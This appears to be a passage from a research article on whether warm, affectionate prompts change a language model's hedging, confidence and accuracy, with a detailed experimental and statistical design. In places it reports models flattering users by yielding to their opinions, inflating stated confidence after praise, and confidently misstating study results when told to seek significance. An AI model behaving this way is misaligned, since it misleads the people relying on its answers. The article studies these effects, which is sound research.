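Without steering, Gemma declined 28.2% of the questions. High-confidence steering made it answer far more of them, but a slightly smaller share of its answers were right. Compared with low-confidence steering, high-confidence steering produced about 30 more right answers and 29 more wrong ones per 100 questions.

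Kumaran and colleagues attribute 67% of the steering effect to a shift in confidence away from declining and towards the four answers. But Gemma picked whichever option had the highest probability, and declining was one of the options. A large enough shift in those probabilities therefore changes the decision by definition, so the 67% results partly from the method. The second phase avoids this problem because the team had measured confidence before the models could decline.

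In the fourth phase, the prompt told the models to decline whenever their confidence was below a threshold, which the team varied from 0% to 100%. GPT-4o declined more often as the threshold rose, and its confidence from the first phase still predicted which questions it would answer. But it didn't follow the threshold exactly, and declined half the time at a threshold of about 46% even when it was 80% confident. Gemma hardly responded to the original instruction, so the team reworded it.

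This suggests that a framing could make a model more willing to commit to an answer either by raising its internal confidence or by lowering the confidence it requires before answering. "I trust you completely" might work in the second way, as a weak instruction to commit. The model would then give more answers that it had little confidence in. The study didn't test emotional prompts, so this remains a hypothesis.

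### A separate direction for hedging

In *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025) found a direction in models' internal activity that controls how much doubt a model expresses. They collected answers to factual questions from three small open models, and a larger model rated the doubt in each answer. They took each model's average activity on questions that got doubtful answers and subtracted its average on questions that got confident ones. Adding the resulting vector to a model's activity made it express more doubt, and subtracting the vector made it express less. A vector from one set of questions also worked on two other sets.

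The doubt the models expressed only partly matched their semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning varies across repeated answers to the same question. In Llama 3.1-8B, the correlation between the two ranged from 0.59 on one set of questions to 0.05 on another.

This mismatch helps identify wrong answers. Across the nine combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy and expressed doubt each detected errors with an average AUROC of about 0.67. A simple statistical model that used both reached 0.72. Some of the gain probably comes from refusals, which express doubt but don't count as errors. In all three models, the gain over semantic entropy alone was largest on the questions the model refused most often.

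Ji and colleagues then used the vector to correct the mismatch. When semantic entropy was high and expressed doubt was low, they added the vector in proportion to the gap. This reduced confident errors by about 30% on average. In Llama 3.1-8B, confident errors fell from 32.4% of questions to 22.3%, and correct answers fell from 48.5% to 46.4%.

About two-thirds of the drop in Llama's confident errors came from questions it now refused to answer, and the rest came from wrong answers it now hedged. So even a vector for expressed doubt affects whether a model answers, as well as how it words the answer. Random vectors also reduced confident errors, but by less. On one set of questions, they lowered the rate from 40.2% to 35.2%, while the real vector lowered it to 26.2%.

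A model can also state higher confidence without doing any further work on the question. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) identified a direction for stated confidence and steered models along it while they were only rating their confidence, not solving the problem. The ratings rose or fell roughly in proportion to the strength of the steering.

### From a warm prompt to calibration

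Researchers can measure emotional tone, internal confidence and expressed doubt separately, and a framing could change one without the others. The tenant's affection might make the "loving" vector more active and remove "probably" from the answer without making repeated answers more consistent. Or it might make the reply friendlier without changing the hedges or the confidence.

Emotion, confidence and hedging probably aren't fully independent inside the model. Kumaran and colleagues found that stated and internal confidence were only moderately correlated (about 0.3 to 0.4), but each helped to predict when a model would decline to answer. The main studies of emotion, confidence and hedging steered different models, so they don't show whether adding an emotion vector also changes a model's confidence or hedging. Sun and colleagues, who steered Llama by pleasantness and intensity, list hedging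 among the behaviours still to test.

The closest test of tone and calibration comes from Nikas, Subramani and Mueller (2026), in *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity*. They mainly studied a direction for ambiguous questions, but as a control they also steered Llama-3.3-70B along a direction for positive and negative sentiment. This had minimal effects on calibration across three sets of questions.

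The result is weak evidence that a warm prompt would be harmless. Nikas and colleagues chose the steering strength that scored best on a combined measure of calibration and usefulness for decisions. This was a reasonable way to test whether sentiment could improve calibration, but it could hide settings that made calibration worse. They also steered at a layer chosen for ambiguity, which may not be where sentiment has the most influence, and they steered sentiment in general rather than affection from a user.

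Emotional text changes a model's internal activity, and strong emotional steering changes how often the model agrees with the user. Zhang and colleagues found that praise raised stated confidence in small models and weakened its connection with internal confidence. It is still unknown whether the emotional activity that an ordinary warm message produces changes how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, because no published experiment appears to have recorded that activity along with the model's confidence, its hedges and the correctness of its answers.

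## How to test whether a framing improves calibration

Existing studies supply nearly all the parts for an experiment that measures how a warm prompt affects accuracy, hedging and confidence at once. Researchers would ask a model the same difficult questions in several tones, score each answer separately for correctness and hedging, and then start a new conversation to ask how confident the model is in each answer. Together, these measures would help show which of the four explanations for a missing caveat is right.

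### Choosing the questions and the wording

The questions need known answers and should be hard enough that the model often gets them wrong. If it gets 98 out of 100 right, a hedge could be useful on only two answers. An accuracy of 50% to 80% with a neutral prompt provides plenty of both right and wrong answers. The model should reply in its own words, since it can't hedge in a single-letter answer to a multiple-choice question.

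Researchers should use separate trial runs to pick the questions. If they keep only the questions that the model missed with the neutral prompt and reuse those answers as the baseline, the baseline accuracy is 0%, so any second attempt will look like an improvement, whatever the prompt's tone. Yang and colleagues avoided this problem when they worked out which puzzles each model could solve. For each conversation, they used the model's first answers in the twelve other versions of that conversation.

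Each question then appears with four kinds of wording. The three added sentences here all have twelve words:

| Wording | Words before the question | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | None | Baseline |
| Warm | "You've always been so good to me, and I trust you completely." | The framing to test |
| Irrelevant | "The bakery on the corner opens early, and it sells bread daily." | Shows what any added text does |
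| Direct | "Be direct when you give me your answer to the following question." | Shows what an instruction does |

The irrelevant sentence matters because unrelated text can change how a model reasons. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) put long passages of Shakespeare before Olympiad mathematics problems. The accuracy of gpt-oss-120b fell from 73.8% to 64.0%, and its reasoning became half as long. They also took nearly finished reasoning from another model, removed the last 64 tokens, and had the model write a new ending. "Maybe" appeared in 23% of the new endings when the prompt contained only the problem, 17% when it also contained 128 tokens of unrelated text, and 9% with 16,000 tokens. A warm sentence is much shorter than 128 tokens, so its effect may be smaller.

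Each framing should be tested with several sentences, because results can depend on the wording. *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) tested three small models under pressure, using a standard script and 12 alternatives written by two authors. On average, the models gave way 13 to 29 percentage points less often with the alternatives. Depending on the wording, one model's rate ranged from 22 points below its rate with the standard script to 8 points above it. A study of warmth therefore needs several warm sentences, preferably by more than one person, and just as many irrelevant and direct ones.

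### Adding the user's opinion

Each wording should also have three versions, in which the user states no belief, a correct belief or an incorrect one, making twelve combinations in total. If a warm message makes a model more likely to agree with the user, the model's accuracy might rise from 80% to 86% when the user is right and fall from 60% to 54% when the user is wrong. The average would stay at 70%, so pooling the two cases would hide the effect.

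The sentence that expresses the belief must be identical in every tone, as in Yang and colleagues' experiment. The wrong belief should also be tempting. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) describes pushing the wrong option that the model already gives the highest probability.

The same paper points out that a prompt with someone's opinion both names a speaker and repeats an answer. The repetition alone might sway a model. Adding a version that mentions the answer without a speaker would test this. Attributing the answer to a third party, as Atwell and colleagues do, would help separate sycophancy from a reasonable response to evidence.

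### Sampling repeatedly

The model should answer every version several times, each time in a new conversation so that its earlier answers can't influence it. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculates that when questions range evenly from impossible to certain, asking each one twice instead of once reduces the variance of the average score by a third, and asking four times halves it. Repetition can't reduce the variance by more than two-thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. After a few answers per question, adding new questions improves precision more than repeating old ones.

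Miller also warns against reducing the noise by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's choice of tokens is. Cacioli (2026) tested three small models at seven temperatures in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*. Between the lowest and the highest temperature, AUROC rose by 0.07 to 0.15 while accuracy fell, in one case from 59.2% to 33.6%. Confidence can therefore become better at separating right answers from wrong ones even as the answers get worse. Because temperature affects both measures, it must be the same for every framing.

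### Scoring correctness and hedging separately

If one judge scores both correctness and hedging, each score can bias the other. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) reports that language models gave hedged interview answers an average rating of 2.61 and confident ones 3.28. A judge with the same preference would report higher accuracy for any framing that removed hedges, even if the answers were no more correct. To prevent this, researchers can use two judges and remove the hedges from each answer before the correctness judge sees it, so that "Probably Paris" becomes "Paris". The hedging judge should see the full wording but not the right answer.

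Balani and Panda (2026), in *Reporting Under Pressure*, show how much a hedge count can miss. They had a model report on summaries of study results under four different instructions, and a judge assessed whether each of the 480 reports had changed its factual claims or its tone. When the instruction was to search hard for signs of significance, the model used far fewer hedges than after a neutral request:

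| Data that the model described | Hedge words per report, neutral | Hedge words per report, seeking significance | Reports with a factual change, seeking significance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large study with no effect | 3.8 | 1.4 | 0 of 30 |
| Study too small to show whether there was an effect | 6.8 | 1.6 | 30 of 30 |

The model used almost the same number of hedges in both cases. For the large study, only the tone had changed. For the small one, most reports confidently stated that there was no effect, which the data could not show.

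The judge did not fully separate the two kinds of change. It labelled 29 of the last 30 reports as changes of tone only, although that label requires the conclusion to stay the same. Both labels came from one prompt, so using a separate judge for each would be safer.

Neither judge should know which framing produced an answer. An answer that begins "I'm touched that you trust me" reveals the framing even if the prompt is hidden. Researchers can delete such lines and then have another model guess the framing. If it guesses right much more than a quarter of the time, the answers still reveal the framing.

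People should also check a sample of the scores for every framing. Yang and colleagues used two judge models from different companies and analysed only the replies on which they agreed. Three people labelled 120 replies without seeing the judges' labels and agreed with the judges on 118. Cacioli's automatic scorer did much worse, rejecting 30.1% of the right answers, partly because the models wrote long answers. It accepted only 1.3% of the wrong ones. Cacioli argues that this affected all temperatures alike. The same assumption would be risky in a test of framing, because a warm message may change the length of an answer, which could change the measured accuracy even if the true accuracy stayed the same.

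### Asking for confidence afterwards

Zhang and colleagues suggest that future researchers get the answer first and ask about confidence later. Kumaran and colleagues used a suitable prompt for this, containing only the question, the answer options and the model's earlier answer. The model replies with one of ten phrases, from "No chance" (0–10%) to "Almost certain" (90–100%). To test a framing, researchers should use this prompt in a new conversation, leaving out the warm sentence and removing the hedges from the earlier answer. The rating then depends on the answer and not on the tone of the exchange, so researchers can compare the hedges with it.

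However, ratings from a new, neutral conversation can't show whether warmth inflates the model's confidence, so researchers can also ask the same confidence question in the original conversation. Suppose a model rates "The landlord will deduct the rent" at 60% in a new conversation. In the original conversation, it rates the same answer at 75% if the user's message was warm and 68% if the message contained the irrelevant sentence instead. Warmth then accounts for 7 of the 15 extra points. The other 8 come from whatever the two versions of the original conversation share, such as the extra confidence that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found in answers that appear as the model's own.

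A study that asks for confidence in only one format could also find a framing effect that another format would not show. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, five small Qwen models rated their confidence with a number, with a phrase, and by choosing whether to answer or pass. Correlations between the three formats ranged from only −0.07 to 0.25. The models gave a number of 90 or more in 87% of cases. In about a quarter of those cases, they still chose to pass when a right answer would earn one point and a wrong one would lose two. A model that is 90% sure should answer, since its expected gain is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 points.

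### Recording internal confidence

The repeated answers are enough to calculate semantic entropy without any further sampling. Researchers with access to token probabilities should record those as well.

Researchers should compare token probabilities across framings and not treat them as ground truth. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that the training that turns a base model into a chatbot made token probabilities less well calibrated in all six models they tested. In Gemma 3 4B, expected calibration error on a multiple-choice exam rose from 0.06 to 0.42.

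Some researchers instead train a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. The study of the Qwen models trained probes to predict whether a model's answers would disagree. In 9 of 11 tests on factual recall, probes of the early layers did no better than a program that used only the words of the question. A framing adds words to the prompt, so a probe might react to those words rather than to a change in certainty.

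### What each explanation predicts

The four explanations predict different changes relative to the neutral prompt. Here, stated confidence is the rating from the new, neutral conversation, and discrimination is how well the hedges separate right answers from wrong ones.

| Explanation | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Discrimination | Errors among flat answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model reasons better | Rises | Rises with accuracy | Stays similar or improves | Fall |
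| Only unneeded hedges disappear | Stays the same | Stays the same | Improves | Fall |
| Hedges disappear whether or not the answer needs them | Stays the same | Stays the same | Gets worse | Rise |
| Any added text has this effect | Same change as with the irrelevant sentence | Same change as with the irrelevant sentence | Same change as with the irrelevant sentence | Same change as with the irrelevant sentence |

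If the warm sentence and the instruction to be direct produce the same pattern of results, the model may be treating affection as a request for a short, firm answer. If the warm sentence lowers accuracy only when the user holds a wrong belief, sycophancy is the more likely cause.

A fall in discrimination needs further analysis, because a model can drop hedges in two ways. It might drop them at random, or its confidence threshold for answering without a hedge might fall, so that it drops them first where its confidence is highest. Cacioli describes this with terms from signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that studies decisions under uncertainty. Sensitivity is how well the evidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and the criterion is how much evidence the model needs before it commits to an answer. The criterion can fall without any loss of sensitivity.

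Hedges alone can't always distinguish these cases. Suppose a model's evidence for right and wrong answers follows two bell curves of equal width, one standard deviation apart. If the model answers without hedging whenever the evidence is above the midpoint, its hedges separate right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.69. If it lowers that cutoff by one standard deviation, the AUROC of its hedges falls to 0.62, although the AUROC of the evidence itself stays at 0.76. Researchers therefore need a graded measure of confidence as well as a record of whether each answer was hedged.

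### Why ECE alone misleads

Suppose a model gives 70% confidence for every answer and 80% of its answers are right, so its ECE is 0.10. Any prompt that adds ten percentage points to every rating lowers the ECE to 0 and even improves the Brier score slightly, from 0.170 to 0.160. But the ratings still don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so AUROC stays at 0.5.

The framing does improve calibration, but only on questions as easy as these. On harder questions, where the model is right 60% of the time, the same ten-point rise in confidence would double the ECE from 0.10 to 0.20. A good test should therefore include an easier set of questions and a harder one.

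Real confidence signals show the same weakness of ECE. The study of the Qwen models compared stated confidence with the agreement among repeated answers on 842 questions:

| Signal | ECE | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.033 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Agreement among answers | 0.068 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Resolution is the part of the Brier score that measures how well confidence separates answers that are likely to be right from those that aren't, so higher is better. Stated confidence had half the ECE but also half the resolution. After rescaling, it mostly stayed near the models' overall accuracy of 28%, which kept its calibration error low but made it less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) describes a similar case, where a judge model tied for the lowest ECE of the methods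 tested but had less than half the resolution of the best one.

ECE also depends on how researchers group the answers into bins. On the same 842 questions, a probe's ECE was 0.050 with 15 bins and 0.034 with 10. That difference could hide a small effect of tone or be mistaken for one.

AUROC can mislead too. Xia and colleagues simulated a confidence score that reflected how hard each question was but did not depend on the answer. It had an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83. A framing could therefore appear to improve discrimination by making a model hedge on questions that look hard. A stricter test is to sample several answers to the same question and check whether the model hedges more often on the wrong answers than on the right ones.

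### One hundred questions, three warm results

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, and readers take a hedged answer to be 60% likely to be right and a flat one 90%. After the neutral prompt, the model hedges 40 answers, of which 20 are wrong. It states the other 60 flatly, and 10 of those are wrong. The Brier score is

$$\text{BS} = \frac{20(0.4)^2 + 20(0.6)^2 + 50(0.1)^2 + 10(0.9)^2}{100} = 0.190$$

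The warm prompt then halves the number of hedged answers to 20. The table gives three ways in which this could happen, with the number of wrong answers in brackets:

| Result | Hedged (wrong) | Flat (wrong) | Accuracy | Errors among flat answers | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral prompt | 40 (20) | 60 (10) | 70% | 16.7% | 0.08 | 0.69 | 0.190 |
| Warm, hedges dropped regardless of need | 20 (10) | 80 (20) | 70% | 25.0% | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.220 |
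| Warm, unneeded hedges dropped | 20 (20) | 80 (10) | 70% | 12.5% | 0.14 | 0.83 | 0.160 |
| Warm, better reasoning | 20 (10) | 80 (10) | 80% | 12.5% | 0.04 | 0.69 | 0.140 |

A hedge count can't distinguish the three warm results, and a user who enjoys direct answers might like them equally. But if the model drops hedges regardless of need, the share of unhedged answers that are wrong rises from one in six to one in four. If it drops only the unneeded hedges, unhedged answers become more reliable, and every remaining hedge is on a wrong answer.

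Both of those results have an ECE of 0.14, which is worse than the neutral prompt's. ECE penalises the useful hedges because readers still take them to mean 60%, although none of the hedged answers is right. A reader who learned what this model's hedges meant could correct for that. The Brier score also penalises the mismatch, but the better sorting improves it enough to beat the neutral prompt's score.

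Unhedged answers are wrong 12.5% of the time both when the model reasons better and when it only drops unneeded hedges, so their error rate can't distinguish the two cases. Overall accuracy does differ, because better reasoning turned ten wrong answers into right ones. AUROC is a misleading sign of better reasoning, because it rises to 0.83 when the model only drops unneeded hedges and stays at 0.69 when its reasoning improves.

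The values of 0.6 and 0.9 are assumptions, so researchers should try others and use human ratings of the hedges where they can. If readers took flat answers as certain, the four Brier scores would be 0.204, 0.252, 0.172 and 0.152, in the same order as before.

### How many questions the test needs

With only 100 questions, a rise from 16.7% to 25% among flat answers could easily be chance. The usual formula for comparing two rates, $p_1$ and $p_2$, gives the number of answers needed in each condition:

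$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2} = \frac{7.85 \times (0.139 + 0.188)}{0.0833^2} \approx 370$$

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. Only 60% of the neutral answers are flat, so getting 370 flat answers takes about 620 questions. The model would answer each question ten times under each of the twelve combinations of tone and belief, for a total of 74,400 answers. That is large but feasible, since Yang and colleagues graded 103,939 replies.

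The calculation assumes independent answers, but ten answers to the same question are not independent. If the correctness of any two of them has a correlation of 0.5, the ten carry about as much information as 1.8 independent answers. At that correlation, researchers who collected 370 flat answers from 37 questions would have the equivalent of about 67 independent answers.

Miller found that ignoring such groups made the standard error on one reading test a third of what it should have been. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an estimate that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. The remedy is to resample whole questions, with all their answers, when calculating the margin of error.

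Asking the same questions in every tone makes the test more sensitive, because differences in difficulty cancel out. Unhedged answers are hard to pair across tones, since a question may get an unhedged answer in one tone and a hedged one in another. Each answer can instead be scored on whether it is both wrong and unhedged, which includes every question in the comparison. In the worked example, 10% of answers are wrong and unhedged after the neutral prompt, compared with 20% when the warm prompt removes hedges whether or not they are needed.

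With separate questions for each tone, detecting that difference takes about 200 questions per tone. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the formula for paired questions:

$$N = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma_D^2}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

Here $\sigma_D^2$ is the variance of the difference on each question. Suppose 12% of questions get a wrong flat answer only after the warm prompt, and 2% only after the neutral one. The variance is 0.14 − 0.10², or 0.13, and $N$ is about 102. Kotawala found a similar reduction across 40 comparisons from a public leaderboard, where pairing typically reduced the required sample size by a factor of 2.15. He also warns that three common methods of calculating it give half the correct number if the user adjusts their results for pairing in the obvious way.

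Small changes in accuracy are much harder to detect. If tone changes the correctness of 10% of answers and raises accuracy by two points overall, the paired test needs nearly 2,000 questions. A study with 620 questions could therefore detect a large rise in confident errors but miss a slight improvement in reasoning.

A nonsignificant result also doesn't prove that accuracy stayed the same. To show that, researchers should decide in advance on the smallest difference that would matter, such as two points, and claim no meaningful change only if the whole confidence interval falls within that limit. Joshi and colleagues' comparison of praise and threats would easily meet this standard.

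### Fixing the analysis in advance

Preregistration means publishing the hypotheses, prompts and planned analysis before collecting the data. It matters here because researchers would have many results to choose from. They could compare each of the three added sentences with the neutral prompt, for each of the three user beliefs, on each of the four measures in the table of predictions. Even if the framings had no effect, about two of those 36 comparisons would be significant by chance.

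Researchers should therefore name their main comparison and their measure of discrimination before seeing the results. The main comparison should be between the warm sentences and the irrelevant ones when the user states no belief. The choice of measure matters because different measures can rank models differently. Cacioli concludes that Mistral-7B separates right answers from wrong ones better than Llama-3-8B, using a measure that assumes bell-shaped distributions. AUROC, which doesn't make that assumption, gives the opposite ranking (0.71 for Mistral and 0.77 for Llama). A researcher who chose between these measures after seeing the results could support either conclusion.

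For the remaining comparisons, Holm's correction raises the standard of evidence. It multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. Three p-values of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.20 become 0.03, 0.06 and 0.20, so only the smallest remains significant at the 0.05 level. The Benjamini-Hochberg method is less strict and limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, can apply either method to every comparison, which prevents researchers from correcting only for the ones they report.

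A study's plan can change for good reasons, but the report should list the changes. Cacioli preregistered a study and documented seven departures from the plan. A new study can plan the irrelevant-text control from the start, which Joshi and colleagues did not do.

Two further checks can show whether the measurements work. The first is a null test, in which researchers run the neutral prompt twice and compare the two sets of answers as if they came from different framings. If they often find significant differences, the analysis is faulty. The second check uses the direct wording. *Demands Are All You Need* found that a demand for a straight answer removes most hedges, so if the hedging score barely falls after a firm demand, the judge is probably missing hedges.

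### A short version for one user

Someone who uses a chatbot through an ordinary app can't see its probabilities, but can still run a small version of the test:

1. Write down 50 questions that the chatbot sometimes gets wrong and whose answers you can check.
2. Ask each one plainly and with the warm sentence, in separate new chats with the memory feature off.
3. Mark each answer as hedged or flat before you look up the right answer.
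4. Count how many flat answers are wrong in each tone, and how many answers are right overall.

A test of this size will detect only a large effect. At the rates in the worked example, 5 of 30 unhedged answers would be wrong after the plain questions and 10 of 40 after the warm ones. The difference is 8 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 19.

For a single important question, repeating the plain version is more useful. The tenant could ask about the deposit in five new chats, without expressing affection or a preferred answer. If three replies say that the landlord will keep the money and two say the opposite, a flat "No" in any one of them deserves little trust. If all five agree, the answer could still be a common misconception or depend on a lease that wasn't in the prompt. To check whether it depends on the lease, the tenant can ask, "What would have to be true for this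 answer to be wrong?"

### Questions with no agreed answer

If the tenant asks "Should I break the lease?", nobody can mark the reply right or wrong. Most of the test no longer works, because accuracy, ECE, AUROC, the Brier score and the error rate of unhedged answers all need a right answer. Researchers can still measure how often the model hedges, whether its repeated answers agree, and how far they move towards the user's opinion, but none of these measures shows how confident the model should be.

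Atwell and colleagues' check for consistency with Bayes' rule can detect when a warm message makes a model's probabilities contradict one another. But consistent probabilities can still be far from the truth, and a question about values may have no probability to estimate.

Some questions with no known answer today will have one later. The tenant will eventually find out what happens to the deposit, so researchers could collect predictions about many deposits and score them afterwards. They can also separate the facts in a decision that can be checked, such as the cost of breaking the lease, from the parts that depend on the tenant, such as the value of a shorter commute.

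Results from factual questions may not carry over to personal decisions. The models Yang and colleagues tested hardly ever gave in to users on established facts but usually did on personal choices. A warm framing could therefore look harmless on a test with an answer key and still strongly affect the advice people ask for when they write to a chatbot as a friend.
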